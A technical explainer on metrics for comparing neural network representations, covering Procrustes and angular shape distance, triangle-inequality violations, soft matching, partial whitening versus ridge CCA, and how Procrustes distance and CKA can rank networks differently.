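Suppose the permitted alignments are rotations of at most 30 degrees. These rotations preserve distances between points, but they do not form a group, because two turns of 30 degrees make a turn of 60. Suppose we compare an irregular cloud of points with a copy turned by 30 degrees and another turned by 60. The copy turned by 30 degrees is at distance zero from each of the other two clouds, but those two are a positive distance apart, which violates the triangle inequality.

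Invertible linear maps have the opposite problem. They form a group but can stretch a representation. Consider three networks with one neuron each, so that an alignment is just multiplication by a nonzero number:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Z | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The best multiplier for matching Y to X is 1, which leaves a distance of 2. Matching Z to X takes a multiplier of 10 and leaves a distance of 0. Matching Y to Z takes a multiplier of 0.1 and leaves a distance of 0.2. The route through Z therefore has length 0.2, a tenth of the direct route. The proof fails at its third line, where the multiplier of 10 enlarges the gap between Z and the aligned Y from 0.2 to 2.

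Linear regression permits any weight matrix, including those with no inverse, so it also loses symmetry. The four-input network from the previous section has two neurons, which respond with 2, −2, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, −1. Regression on this pair perfectly predicts a single neuron that responds with 1, −1, 0, 0, so the share of variance explained, R², is 1. In the other direction, regression recovers the first neuron of the pair but misses the second, which accounts for 2 of the total squared norm of 10, so R² is 0.8. This asymmetry is reasonable if the question is whether one representation can predict another.

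### Changing the scale of a score

A similarity score can fail the triangle inequality on one scale and satisfy it on another. Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, compares three ways to turn a cosine into a dissimilarity. For vectors that point at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, they give these values:

| Dissimilarity | 0° to 45° | 45° to 90° | Sum | 0° to 90° directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
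| 1 − cos θ | 0.293 | 0.293 | 0.586 | 1 |
| Chord, √(2 − 2 cos θ) | 0.765 | 0.765 | 1.531 | 1.414 |
| Angle θ | 45° | 45° | 90° | 90° |

Only 1 − cos θ breaks the triangle inequality. It equals half the squared length of the chord, and squaring exaggerates long distances relative to short ones. For example, for the points 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances of the two shorter steps add up to only 2.

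Squared Procrustes distance also violates the triangle inequality. If a centred activation matrix of norm 1 is compared with copies of itself scaled by 2 and by 3, neighbouring matrices are 1 apart and the outer two are 2 apart. The squared distances are therefore 1, 1 and 4, and 4 is more than 1 + 1. Squaring does no harm when the aim is only to make a distance small. For example, *Knowledge distillation through geometry-aware representational alignment* (2025) uses the squared formula to train a small network to imitate the representations of a larger one. But squared distances should not be used in a method that relies on the triangle inequality.

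Although 1 − cos θ can violate the triangle inequality, its direct value is never more than twice the sum along a detour. This bound holds because chord length is a metric. If the two legs of the detour have chord lengths p and q, the direct chord is at most p + q, and (p + q)² ≤ 2p² + 2q². Since 1 − cos θ is half the squared chord length, the same factor of two applies to it. The ratio comes close to 2 when the angles are small. For two steps of 10 degrees, the sum is 0.030 and the direct value is 0.060.

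Williams and colleagues recommend converting CKA into a metric by taking its arccosine. CKA is the cosine of the angle between two kernel matrices, so its arccosine is that angle, which satisfies the triangle inequality by the proof above. Taking the arccosine also works for the usual form of RSA, which compares two tables of distances by Spearman's rank correlation. That correlation is the cosine of the angle between two lists of centred ranks.

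*Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) proves that subtracting either of its two ordinal scores, TSI and QSI, from 1 gives a metric, provided that representations the score treats as identical are counted as one. Satisfying the triangle inequality is therefore no reason in itself to prefer Procrustes distance to every alternative.

Satisfying the triangle inequality does not make a measure informative. Boytsov and Nyberg (2019), in *Pruning Algorithms for Low-Dimensional Non-metric k-NN Search*, describe TriGen, a method that repairs a symmetric dissimilarity by applying an increasing function that stretches small values more than large ones. A strong enough stretch removes every violation of the inequality. But in the limit, all distinct objects end up the same distance apart, which is a valid metric with no information about which objects are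 similar.

### Violations in real data

Williams and colleagues tested whether violations of the triangle inequality occur outside constructed examples. They examined 1 minus the mean canonical correlation, a dissimilarity used in earlier studies. With the whitening parameter a set to 1, this quantity equals 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angular shape distance. They expected violations to be most common in large collections with many similar networks, because the cosine departs most from a straight line at small angles.

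One dataset covered 48 regions of the mouse brain. For each region, the recorded neurons were pooled, their responses were averaged over ten showings of a 1,600-frame film clip, and the neurons were summarised by 100 principal components. The other dataset held 2,000 image classifiers from NAS-Bench-101, a public collection of more than 400,000 network designs. A pair of networks counted as violating the triangle inequality if the distance between them was greater than the total distance through some third network.

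| Dissimilarity | Representations | Pairs tested | Pairs with a violation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − cos θ | Mouse brain regions | 1,128 | 17 | 1.5% |
| 1 − cos θ | First layer of NAS-Bench-101 networks | 100,000 | 10,128 | 10.1% |
| RSA | Mouse brain regions | 1,128 | 14 | 1.2% |

The higher rate in NAS-Bench-101 fits their expectation. All the networks have the same first-layer design, so their representations there differ only through training. But the size of the collection also affects the rate. A pair of brain regions has only 46 possible detours through a third region, while a pair among 2,000 networks has up to 1,998 through a third network, and one detour shorter than the direct distance is enough to violate the triangle inequality.

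Counting triples instead of pairs removes this effect, and Boytsov and Nyberg endorse measuring how far a dissimilarity is from a metric by the share of random triples that break the triangle inequality. The pair counts give only a range for this share. The 48 brain regions form 17,296 triples, and in each triple only the longest side can exceed the sum of the other two. Each of the 17 pairs belongs to 46 triples and is too long in at least one of them, so between 17 and 17 × 46 = 782 triples break the inequality, or 0.1% to 4.5% of the total.

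Williams and colleagues also checked whether using 1 − cos θ instead of θ affects later analysis. They grouped the brain regions by hierarchical clustering, which starts with each region as its own cluster and repeatedly merges two clusters until a single tree, or dendrogram, contains them all. The trees built from 1 − cos θ and from θ were 85.1% similar.

The remaining difference is hard to attribute to the violations. The two measures rank all pairs in the same order, because θ grows whenever 1 − cos θ does. However, the clustering used Ward's method, which merges the clusters whose union adds least to the spread around cluster means, so it depends on the sizes of the distances as well as their order. Even the angle and the chord, which are both true metrics, could therefore produce different trees. The 85.1% figure measures the whole effect of changing the scale, including the violations,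 and their part can't be separated out without knowing how much the angle and chord trees differ.

### What search and clustering need

Nearest-neighbour search benefits most directly from the triangle inequality. Suppose a researcher wants to find every network within some distance of a query network q. Without further structure, the search has to compare q with each network in the collection. Rearranging the triangle inequality gives a shortcut:

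d(q, y) ≥ d(q, z) − d(z, y).

If the distances on the right are known and their difference exceeds the search radius, y cannot be a match, and the search can skip it. Search trees apply this rule to whole groups of objects at once. Boytsov and Nyberg found that one such tree returned exact results 1,600 times faster than comparing the query with every text, on a collection that represented each text with eight numbers.

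The rule can discard true matches if the triangle inequality fails. Suppose q, y and z point at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, and the search radius is 0.5 on the scale 1 − cos θ. The rule gives a minimum distance of 1 − 0.293 = 0.707 between q and y, so the search skips y, although the true distance is 0.293. With angles, the rule gives a minimum of 90 − 45 = 45 degrees, which is the true angle between them.

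Since 1 − cos θ and θ rank neighbours identically, switching to the angle solves the problem without changing the correct answer. Schubert also derives bounds that apply to the cosines themselves. Writing s for cosine similarity,

s(x, y) ≥ s(x, z) s(z, y) − √[(1 − s(x, z)²)(1 − s(z, y)²)],

and changing the minus sign to a plus gives an upper bound. These bounds come from angles and are tighter than those from chords. If both known similarities are 0.5, the angle guarantees a similarity of at least −0.5, while the chord guarantees only −1. Because the angular shape distance is a metric, the same bounds hold for cosine shape similarity.

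The gain in speed may still be small for collections of networks. Boytsov and Nyberg warn that exact search trees can become as slow as comparing every item when the data have about a dozen dimensions, and Williams and colleagues needed around 20 dimensions to represent their shape distances accurately. Approximate search can work without a true metric. Boytsov and Nyberg obtained accurate results with it on data of moderate dimension, using several dissimilarities that are not metrics, including 1 − cos θ.

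For clustering, the triangle inequality mostly supports worst-case guarantees. The standard k-center task is to choose k centres so that the largest distance from any object to its nearest centre is as small as possible. A simple method starts with any object and repeatedly adds the object farthest from the centres chosen so far. If some object is still at distance r from its nearest centre after k choices, then that object and the k centres are k + 1 objects that are all at least r apart. With any other choice of k centres, at least two of these objects must be assigned to the same centre. If both lie within R of that centre, the triangle inequality gives r ≤ 2R. The largest distance under the simple method is therefore at most twice the optimum.

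With 1 − cos θ, the weaker inequality derived earlier raises the factor in this guarantee from 2 to 4. But the method uses only the order of the distances, so it picks the same centres with 1 − cos θ as with θ.

Hierarchical clustering has to do well at every number of clusters, with each clustering nested inside the next. *Fully dynamic hierarchical diameter k-clustering and k-center* (2019) credits Dasgupta and Long with an algorithm that stays within a factor of 8 of the best k-center solution at every level. Arutyunova and Röglin (2022), in *The Price of Hierarchical Clustering*, proved that the best factor a hierarchy can always achieve is exactly 4. When the goal is to minimize the largest diameter, which is the greatest distance between two members of the same cluster, the factor is 3 + 2√2, or about 5.83.

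Average-link clustering repeatedly merges the two clusters with the smallest average distance between their members. Laber and Batista (2024), in *On the cohesion and separability of average-link for hierarchical agglomerative clustering*, prove that for any symmetric dissimilarity, the average distance within any of the resulting clusters never exceeds the average distance between any two of them. They also prove that if the dissimilarity satisfies the triangle inequality, no cluster's diameter exceeds 2Hₙ times the smallest average distance between clusters, where n is the number of objects and Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. This factor is about 8.9 for 48 brain regions and about 16.4 for 2,000 networks.

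Such loose bounds are unlikely to decide a scientific conclusion, and nothing in the mouse data suggests that 17 bad pairs out of 1,128 did. A better practical reason to use a metric is that taking an arccosine requires almost no computation, preserves every ranking, and makes search shortcuts valid. The case for a metric is stronger when no change of scale can turn a measure into one, as happens with some ways of matching single neurons.

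### Matching neurons one to one

Permutations form a group, and they preserve distances, so Proposition 1 applies to them. The resulting distance,

d(X, Y) = min ‖X − YΠ‖,

where Π runs over all reorderings of the neurons, treats two networks as equivalent only if their neurons match one to one. For this metric Williams and colleagues do not centre the activations first.

Ten neurons have more than 3.6 million orderings, so checking each one is impractical for real layers. Expanding the square as before leaves only tr(XᵀYΠ) to maximise, which means choosing one entry from each row and column of XᵀY with the largest possible sum. This is the linear assignment problem, which can be solved in O(N³) operations. Building XᵀY takes another O(MN²), so the total running time grows at the same rate as for Procrustes distance.

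In the four-input example, XᵀY has rows (0, 4) and (−2, 0). If only permutations are allowed, keeping the neurons in order selects the two zeros, while swapping them selects 4 and −2, which sum to 2. The squared distance is 10 + 4 − 2 × 2 = 10, so the distance is about 3.16, compared with 1.41 for Procrustes distance. The permutation distance is larger because the second neuron of X and the first neuron of Y have opposite responses, and a permutation cannot flip a neuron's sign as an orthogonal transformation can. Permutations are a subset of the orthogonal transformations, so the permutation distance is never smaller than the Procrustes distance between the same matrices.

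### Soft matching for networks of different widths

One-to-one matching requires equal numbers of neurons. Padding with zeros would force the extra neurons to match silent ones. Khosla and Williams, in *Soft Matching Distance*, instead let each neuron divide its match among several partners. If X has N_X neurons with response columns xᵢ, and Y has N_Y neurons with response columns yⱼ, their distance is

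d(X, Y) = √(min Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖²).

The entry Pᵢⱼ is the strength of the match between neuron i and neuron j. All entries are nonnegative, each row of P sums to 1/N_X, and each column sums to 1/N_Y. Khosla and Williams compare this to shipping goods between warehouses, where each sender ships all its stock, each receiver gets its full order, and the shipping cost depends on the distance. When both networks have N neurons, there is an optimal P that matches each neuron to exactly one neuron in the other network, and the result is the one-to-one distance divided by √N.

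For example, if Y contains each neuron of X twice, every neuron in X can split its match between its two copies, so the soft matching distance is zero. The Procrustes distance is positive because duplicating the neurons makes Y larger by a factor of √2, but the angular shape distance is zero.

The divided matches do not form a group, so the triangle inequality needs a different proof. Soft matching distance is a 2-Wasserstein distance in which each neuron is a point in M-dimensional space. Joining a transport plan from Y to Z with one from Z to X gives a valid plan from Y to X, and this replaces the step in the proof above that combines two alignments. Computing the distance takes O(N³ log N) operations for networks with N neurons.

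A looser approach, semi-matching, pairs each neuron with its most correlated partner in the other network, even if several neurons share the same partner. If X and Y are three-neuron networks whose neurons are all uncorrelated, and Z is a six-neuron network containing the neurons of both, the semi-matching score is 1 between X and Z, 1 between Y and Z, and 0 between X and Y. Converted to dissimilarities, these scores violate the triangle inequality, because X and Y are both at distance zero from Z but a positive distance from each other. Neither an arccosine nor any other rescaling that keeps identical networks at distance zero can fix this. The soft matching correlation score, which averages the correlations of matched neurons, is only 0.5 between Z and each of the smaller networks.

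To test whether neuron axes agree across networks, Khosla and Williams gradually rotated the activations of one network in each pair of trained image classifiers. The soft matching score fell steadily as the rotation grew, even between networks with different designs or training datasets. They also compared four image classifiers with human brain scans. With linear regression, all combinations of model and brain region scored similarly, but with soft matching, convolutional networks scored higher than transformers as models of the ventral stream, the visual pathway associated with object recognition.

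*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) uses the correlation version to compare networks that may spread the same features differently across their neurons.

Requiring every neuron to have a match is a weakness when some neurons contain only noise. In *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence*, Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026) allow a chosen fraction of neurons to stay unmatched. In one simulation, model A contained all 100 neurons of a reference network plus 60 noise neurons, while model B had 100 neurons, of which only 80 matched the reference. Ordinary soft matching gave B the higher score (0.415, against 0.339 for A), while the partial version gave A the higher score (0.715, against 0.645 for B).

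Partial matching can violate the triangle inequality. If only half the total weight has to match, the six-neuron network Z is again at zero distance from both X and Y, which remain a positive distance apart. Alex Williams co-wrote both this paper and the 2021 paper that argued for proper metrics, and here he and his colleagues give up the triangle inequality to gain robustness to noise. That seems sensible for comparing two recordings or choosing between two models, where the analysis doesn't rely on distances through a third network. It is riskier for clustering a large collection, because one broad network can make unrelated networks appear close.

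### Convolutional layers

In many image networks, a layer's response to one picture is an h × w grid of positions, with c values called channels at each position. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters everywhere, so shifting the picture shifts the response. The simplest way to compute Procrustes distance is to flatten the grid into one row of hwc numbers. A rotation can then mix any position with any other, so the distance between a layer and a copy of it is zero even if the copy's positions are scrambled, as long as they are scrambled the same way for every picture.

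Williams and colleagues use a smaller group that preserves the grid structure. It allows any orthogonal transformation of the channels, as long as the same one is applied at every position, and shifts of the whole grid up, down or sideways. Positions that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. These alignments preserve distances and form a group, so Proposition 1 applies. In a demonstration with stacked images of handwritten digits, this metric treated shifted digits as equivalent and distinguished them from scrambled ones, while the flattened metric treated all of them as equivalent.

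Testing every shift is slow, with a running time of O(Mh²w²c² + hwc³). The best shift was usually close to zero in the networks tested, so shifts were dropped and only the transformation of the channels was kept. The calculation then becomes an ordinary Procrustes problem on a matrix with Mhw rows and c columns, in which each row is one position in one picture.

For 10,000 pictures and a 32-by-32 grid with 128 channels, building the cross-covariance for the channel-only metric takes about 170 billion multiplications. The flattened version has 131,072 columns and takes about 13 trillion, even when using kernel matrices to reduce the number of multiplications. The channel-only metric requires both grids to have the same height and width, so if they differ, the smaller one must first be enlarged by interpolation. It also counts a shifted pattern as a difference, which the version that allows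 shifts would ignore.

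## How does partial whitening connect Procrustes distance to canonical correlation analysis?

Unlike CCA, Procrustes distance depends on how strongly a network's activity varies along each direction. Letting the alignment stretch the activations would break the triangle inequality, so Williams and colleagues first rescale each network's activations towards equal variance in every direction, using only that network's data, and then find the best rotation. The whitening parameter a controls how far this rescaling goes.

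### What the map does to singular values

For a centred activation matrix X, partial whitening gives

Xₐ = X(aI + (1 − a)(XᵀX)^(−½)),

where the power −½ means the inverse of the matrix square root. (The original formula has XᵀCX in place of XᵀX, which is the same thing once X is centred.)

The singular value decomposition X = USVᵀ shows what this does. Each column of V is a direction in the space of neurons, the matching column of U is the pattern of responses along it, and the singular value s is its strength. Since XᵀX = VS²Vᵀ, its inverse square root is VS⁻¹Vᵀ. Substituting this gives

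Xₐ = USVᵀV(aI + (1 − a)S⁻¹)Vᵀ = U(aS + (1 − a)I)Vᵀ.

Partial whitening keeps the directions and patterns the same and changes each singular value s to a·s + (1 − a). For a network with singular values 10, 1 and 0.1, setting a = 0.5 gives 5.5, 1 and 0.55. Setting a = 0 makes all three equal to 1.

### The two ends

At a = 1 the map leaves X unchanged, so the best rotation gives ordinary Procrustes distance and the angular shape distance.

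At a = 0 it leads to CCA. CCA looks for weight matrices W_X and W_Y that maximise tr(W_XᵀXᵀYW_Y), under the constraint that the columns of XW_X are uncorrelated and have length 1, and likewise for YW_Y. As a formula, the constraint on X is W_XᵀXᵀXW_X = I. The *Supplementary Information* to the 2021 paper defines H_X = (XᵀX)^½W_X, which simplifies the constraint to H_XᵀH_X = I, so H_X is orthogonal. With the same substitution for Y, the quantity to maximise becomes

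tr(H_XᵀX₀ᵀY₀H_Y) = tr(X₀ᵀY₀Q), with Q = H_YH_Xᵀ.

This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem for the whitened matrices X₀ and Y₀. Its maximum is the nuclear norm of X₀ᵀY₀, whose singular values are the canonical correlations ρᵢ. If both networks have N independent directions, each whitened matrix has N singular values of 1 and therefore norm √N. The cosine of the angle is then

cos θ = (1/N) Σᵢ ρᵢ,

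the mean canonical correlation. Its arccosine is a true metric by Proposition 2. *Provable Subspace Identification of Nonlinear Multi-view CCA* (2026), which studies how to recover shared causes from several kinds of measurement, also writes the CCA objective as the nuclear norm of a whitened cross-covariance, and notes that whitening leaves only an orthogonal ambiguity.

In the four-input example from earlier, the singular values are √8 and √2 for X, and √2 twice for Y. The angle between the networks falls from 18.4 degrees at a = 1 (Procrustes) to 12.8 degrees at a = 0.5 and zero at a = 0 (canonical correlation analysis), where whitening has made the two bars of X's cross equal in length.

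If X has n_X independent directions and Y has n_Y, the cosine of the angle θ is the sum of the canonical correlations divided by √(n_X n_Y). The usual mean canonical correlation divides the same sum by the smaller of n_X and n_Y, so the two can differ when the networks differ in size. Suppose a network with 100 directions contains all 10 directions of a narrower one. The mean canonical correlation is 1, but cos θ is 10/√1000, or 0.316, and the angle is 71.6 degrees. The arccosine of the usual mean would not be a metric, because two unrelated narrow networks could both be at distance zero from a wide one that contains them. Semi-matching fails to be a metric for the same reason.

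Full whitening discards the relative strengths of the directions, whereas the angular distance at a = 1 keeps them. The kernel matrix becomes UUᵀ, which depends only on the set of response patterns that weighted sums of the neurons can produce. A pattern that accounts for 90% of a network's variance then counts as much as one that accounts for 0.01%.

### Ridge regularisation flattens the other end

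Statisticians usually stabilise CCA with a ridge, a positive constant λ added to the covariance matrix before inverting it. The whitened matrix becomes X(XᵀX + λI)^(−½), and each singular value s becomes s/√(s² + λ). As λ shrinks to zero, this approaches full whitening. As λ grows, all the values approach s/√λ, which is the original representation apart from its overall scale. Ridge CCA therefore connects the same two ends, but by a different route:

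| Original singular value | Partial whitening, a = 0.5 | Ridge, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.707 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.0995 |
| 0.001 | 0.5005 | 0.001 |

In both columns the first value is exactly 10 times the third, so only the middle direction's relative strength distinguishes the methods. Partial whitening leaves it 5.5 times weaker than the strongest direction and 1.8 times stronger than the third, while for the ridge these ratios are 1.4 and 7.1. Partial whitening thus evens out the weak directions and mostly preserves the ratios among the strong ones, whereas the ridge evens out the strong directions and preserves the ratios among the weak ones. In the last row, partial whitening has raised a direction with near-zero strength to half its fully whitened strength, and the ridge has left it near zero.

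The 2021 paper does not keep the two methods apart. Its main text defines partial whitening by the formula above and says that for a > 0 the resulting values can be viewed as ridge-regularised canonical correlations, referring readers to the supplement. But Supplement C.4 derives them from another map,

X((1 − a)XᵀX + aI)^(−½),

which turns s into s/√((1 − a)s² + a). This is ridge CCA with λ = a/(1 − a), apart from a common scale factor. It agrees with the main formula at a = 0 and a = 1 but not in between. At a = 0.5, for instance, it turns 10, 1 and 0.1 into 1.41, 1 and 0.141. Both maps give true metrics, so the proofs are unaffected, but a distance reported "at a = 0.5" is ambiguous unless the study also gives the formula.

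### Why whitening amplifies noise

Measurement noise usually spreads over many directions, while much of a network's systematic activity is concentrated in a few. The weakest directions of a recording therefore tend to contain mostly noise, and whitening gives them the same weight as the strongest. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) reports that in a network trained on handwritten digits, the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix ranged from about 0.015 to 36.6 before whitening brought them all to 1. Since amplitudes scale with the square root of these eigenvalues, the weakest direction grew about 49-fold relative to the strongest.

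To see how this can affect a distance, suppose two networks share the three response patterns with singular values 10, 1 and 0.1. Each also has 100 noise directions with singular value 0.001, and the noise in one network is uncorrelated with everything in the other.

| Preprocessing | Share of squared norm due to noise | Angle between the networks |
|---|---|---|
| None (a = 1) | 0.0001% | 0.08° |
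| Ridge, λ = 1 | 0.007% | 0.66° |
| Partial whitening, a = 0.9 | 1.2% | 8.9° |
| Partial whitening, a = 0.5 | 44% | 56.1° |
| Full whitening (a = 0) | 97% | 88.3° |

At a = 0 the networks look almost unrelated, although they differ only in noise that is 10,000 times weaker than their strongest direction. Partial whitening gives limited protection against this because it raises even the weakest direction to at least 1 − a. The ridge does better here only because λ is far larger than the squared singular values of the noise. With λ = 10⁻⁶, the angle would be 86.8 degrees.

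The arithmetic is the same if the 100 weak directions carry real information. The whitened distance then correctly reflects a large difference in what the networks represent, which Procrustes distance misses. The activation matrices alone may not show whether these directions carry information or noise. Repeated recordings of the same inputs can help, because real responses recur across recordings, unlike independent noise.

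### A trap between the ends

The expression a·s + (1 − a) adds a quantity that has units to a pure number. If X contains firing rates, switching from spikes per millisecond to spikes per second multiplies each singular value s by 1,000 but leaves 1 − a unchanged. For example, singular values of 10, 1 and 0.1 in spikes per millisecond become 10,000, 1,000 and 100 in spikes per second. At a = 0.5, partial whitening changes the first set to 5.5, 1 and 0.55, and the second to 5,000.5, 500.5 and 50.5. The second set is close to half the original values, so apart from that scaling the representation is almost unwhitened.

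The angle depends only on the ratios between singular values, so multiplying both networks by c has the same effect as replacing a with

a′ = ac / (ac + 1 − a).

For a = 0.5 and c = 1,000, the effective setting is 0.999. With the same a and c = 1/1,000, it is 0.001, which is close to CCA. The effective setting is independent of c only at the end points, a = 0 and a = 1.

If only one network changes scale, the two receive different amounts of whitening. At a = 0.5, a network with singular values 10, 1 and 0.1 is 6.1 degrees away from a copy of itself whose responses are all ten times as strong. This angle is zero at a = 0 and a = 1, and the survey by Klabunde and colleagues correctly claims scale invariance only at these two values. *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (Lange, Kwok and colleagues, 2022) lists the angular distance as scale-invariant without restricting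 a, because the distance divides by the norms of the matrices. But this division comes after whitening, when the difference in scale has already changed the ratios between the singular values.

The number of inputs, M, causes the same problem. Singular values grow with √M as inputs of the same kind are added, and the published formula uses XᵀCX as the covariance matrix without dividing it by M. For a fixed value of a between 0 and 1, the distance therefore moves towards Procrustes distance as M grows. The ridge version in Supplement C.4 moves towards CCA instead, because a fixed ridge matters less as s² grows. Lange and colleagues divide the covariance by M, which removes the dependence on the number of inputs but not on units.

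Williams and colleagues' software, netrep, does not correct either problem. It computes XᵀX without dividing by M. After whitening, it rescales the responses to restore their original total variance, but this multiplies all the singular values by the same factor, which cancels in the angle. The factor does affect the Euclidean distance, which users can select instead of the default angle. Under that distance, a network and a copy with doubled responses are a positive distance apart even at a = 0, so the distance is no longer invariant to every invertible linear map.

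A comment in the netrep code mentions an alternative that would solve both problems for the angle, which is to replace each singular value s with sᵃ. At a = 0.5, values of 10, 1 and 0.1 become 3.16, 1 and 0.316. Multiplying X by c then multiplies every value by cᵃ, and this common factor cancels in the angle. Setting a = 1 still leaves the values unchanged, and a = 0 still whitens fully. In the noise example, the angle at a = 0.5 is 7.7 degrees instead of 56.1. Another remedy is to scale each centred matrix to a standard size before whitening, for example so that its squared singular values average 1.

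### Looser equivalence needs more inputs

An alignment with more free parameters can more easily fit chance patterns in a small sample. For a layer of 256 neurons, an orthogonal matrix has 32,640 free parameters and an invertible one has 65,536. Whitening also makes the distance depend on low-variance directions, which are the hardest to estimate.

If two networks of 100 neurons produce only independent noise of equal strength in every direction, their true canonical correlations are all zero. But the mean canonical correlation measured on about 200 inputs is about 0.64, and on 10,000 inputs it is still about 0.085. Procrustes distance would do no better here, because this noise is already nearly white. Procrustes distance has an advantage when a few strong directions dominate, because it then behaves roughly as if the networks had only a few neurons, while CCA still averages over all 100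 directions.

Williams and colleagues tested this on two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. They varied the number of inputs per neuron and computed distances that ignore permutations, orthogonal transformations or all invertible linear maps, plus the partially whitened distance at a = 0.5. The distance that ignores all invertible linear maps needed more inputs to settle than the stricter ones. This supports the general rule, but the a = 0.5 result is harder to interpret. If the experiment used the published formula, adding inputs both reduced sampling error and moved the distance towards Procrustes distance, so either effect could explain a curve that is still changing.

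### How studies choose a

Published analyses mostly set a to 0 or 1. Williams and colleagues say that a > 0 is typically necessary because covariance matrices are often singular or close to it, and they used a = 1 to analyse brain regions and image classifiers. The netrep software also defaults to a = 1, and its guide recommends starting there. Recent studies have also used a = 1, including one by He and colleagues, who centred each representation and scaled it to norm 1 without whitening it. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) used Procrustes alignment alongside soft matching, linear regression and RSA, so it varied the permitted flexibility by changing methods rather than adjusting a.

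Lange and colleagues chose a = 0 when measuring shape distances between layers of image classifiers on 1,000 test images. They reasoned that ignoring more transformations makes distances easier to interpret across layers of different shapes and types. They first reduced wide layers to 100 principal components, which they acknowledge weakens the invariance they wanted. Stretching a layer can change which components are among the top 100, and whitening cannot restore a component that PCA has removed.

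None of these studies derives the value of a from a general criterion. Cross-validation, which fits the alignment on some inputs and measures the distance on others, helps detect overfitting but can't determine a by itself. In the noise example, the angle at a = 1 would be smaller than at a = 0 even with unlimited inputs, because the two settings give different weights to the same directions.

There are principled arguments for both a = 0 and a = 1. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* treats whitening as a standard choice of coordinates, because a network can compensate for an invertible linear change in one layer without changing its output. In its CIFAR-10 experiment, more uneven stretching changed the cosine similarities between responses and their nearest neighbours, although the network's function stayed the same. That favours a = 0 for studying what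 the next layer could extract. Kornblith and colleagues point out that gradient descent learns first along high-variance directions, which favours a = 1 for studying training.

Ridge regularisation is easier to interpret than the partial whitening formula at intermediate settings. In *GULP*, Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues construct a family of distances that bound how much two representations can differ in performance on regularised linear prediction tasks. Harvey and colleagues also connect similarity measures to linear decoders. A researcher who knows how strongly the intended predictor penalises large weights therefore has a reason to choose a particular λ. No comparable argument supports a = 0.5 in partial whitening. A study that uses such a value should also report the scale of its activations, the number of inputs and whether it divided the covariance by that number.

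## Why can Procrustes distance and CKA rank the same networks differently?

Whitening gives a network's weak directions more influence, while CKA gives the strongest directions even more influence than Procrustes distance does. CKA is otherwise similar to cosine shape similarity, the cosine of the angular shape distance. Both ignore rotations, reflections, shifts and overall scale. Both equal 1 exactly when the two kernel matrices are proportional and 0 exactly when the cross-covariance is zero, so they disagree only between these extremes.

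### Singular values and their squares

Let σ₁, σ₂ and so on be the singular values of the cross-covariance XᵀY. Then

cos θ = Σᵢ σᵢ / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖),

CKA = Σᵢ σᵢ² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

The numerator of the Procrustes similarity is the nuclear norm of the cross-covariance, which is the sum of its singular values, while the numerator of linear CKA is the squared Frobenius norm, which is the sum of their squares. Suppose one singular value is 50 and a hundred others are 1. The small ones make up two thirds of the sum but less than 4% of the sum of squares.

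Kornblith and colleagues show in an appendix that the Frobenius norm, like the nuclear norm, is the maximum in an alignment problem. It is the largest value of tr(XᵀYW) over all matrices W with tr(WᵀW) = 1, whereas the nuclear norm is the maximum over orthogonal matrices Q. An orthogonal Q gives every direction a weight of 1. The squared weights in W must sum to 1, and the trace is largest when the weights are proportional to the singular values of XᵀY. In the example, W gives the large direction a weight of 0.98 and each small one a weight of 0.02.

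Both scores come from the same matrix, so reporting both takes little extra work. *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?* (2026) reports both for models that turn scientific articles into vectors, using a version of CKA that corrects for inflated scores in small samples.

### A reversal

Consider four networks built from one strong response pattern and a hundred weak ones. The patterns within each network are mutually orthogonal.

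| Network | Large direction | Hundred small directions |
|---|---|---|
| A | Singular value 10 | Singular value 1 each |
| B | Same as A | Singular value 1 each, but orthogonal to all of A's |
| C | Same pattern as A, singular value 5 | Same as A |
| D | None | Same as A |

When two networks share a direction, its singular value in the cross-covariance is the product of its singular values in the two networks. A and B share only the large direction, which contributes 10 × 10 = 100. Both have squared norm 100 + 100 = 200, and both kernel matrices have squared Frobenius norm 10⁴ + 100 = 10,100. Therefore

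cos θ(A, B) = 100/200 = 0.50,

CKA(A, B) = 100²/10,100 = 0.990.

A and C share every direction. The large one contributes 10 × 5 = 50 and the small ones contribute 1 each. C has squared norm 125, and its kernel matrix has squared norm 5⁴ + 100 = 725, so

cos θ(A, C) = 150/√(200 × 125) = 0.949,

CKA(A, C) = (50² + 100)/√(10,100 × 725) = 0.961.

| Compared with A | Cosine shape similarity | Angular shape distance | CKA |
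|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.50 | 60.0° | 0.990 |
| C | 0.949 | 18.4° | 0.961 |
| D | 0.707 | 45.0° | 0.100 |

A's nearest neighbour is C by shape distance and B by CKA. Taking the arccosine or square of either score cannot remove this reversal. It also doesn't depend on removing size, since the ordinary Procrustes distance from A is 14.1 for B and 5 for C. Ding and colleagues point out that for networks with the same directions, the squared Procrustes distance is the sum of squared differences between their singular values, which for A and C is (10 − 5)² = 25.

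The large direction accounts for half of A's variance but 99% of the squared norm of A's kernel matrix. CCA, which weights all directions equally, gives it a weight of 1/101, or about 1%. Procrustes distance therefore lies between CCA and CKA in how heavily it weights strong directions.

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, derived the effect of damaging a single direction. They replaced a network's responses along principal component k with random noise of the same variance and compared the result with the original. If λᵢ is the i-th eigenvalue of the kernel matrix, which is the square of a singular value of X, then

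cos θ ≈ 1 − λₖ / Σᵢ λᵢ,

CKA ≈ 1 − λₖ² / Σᵢ λᵢ².

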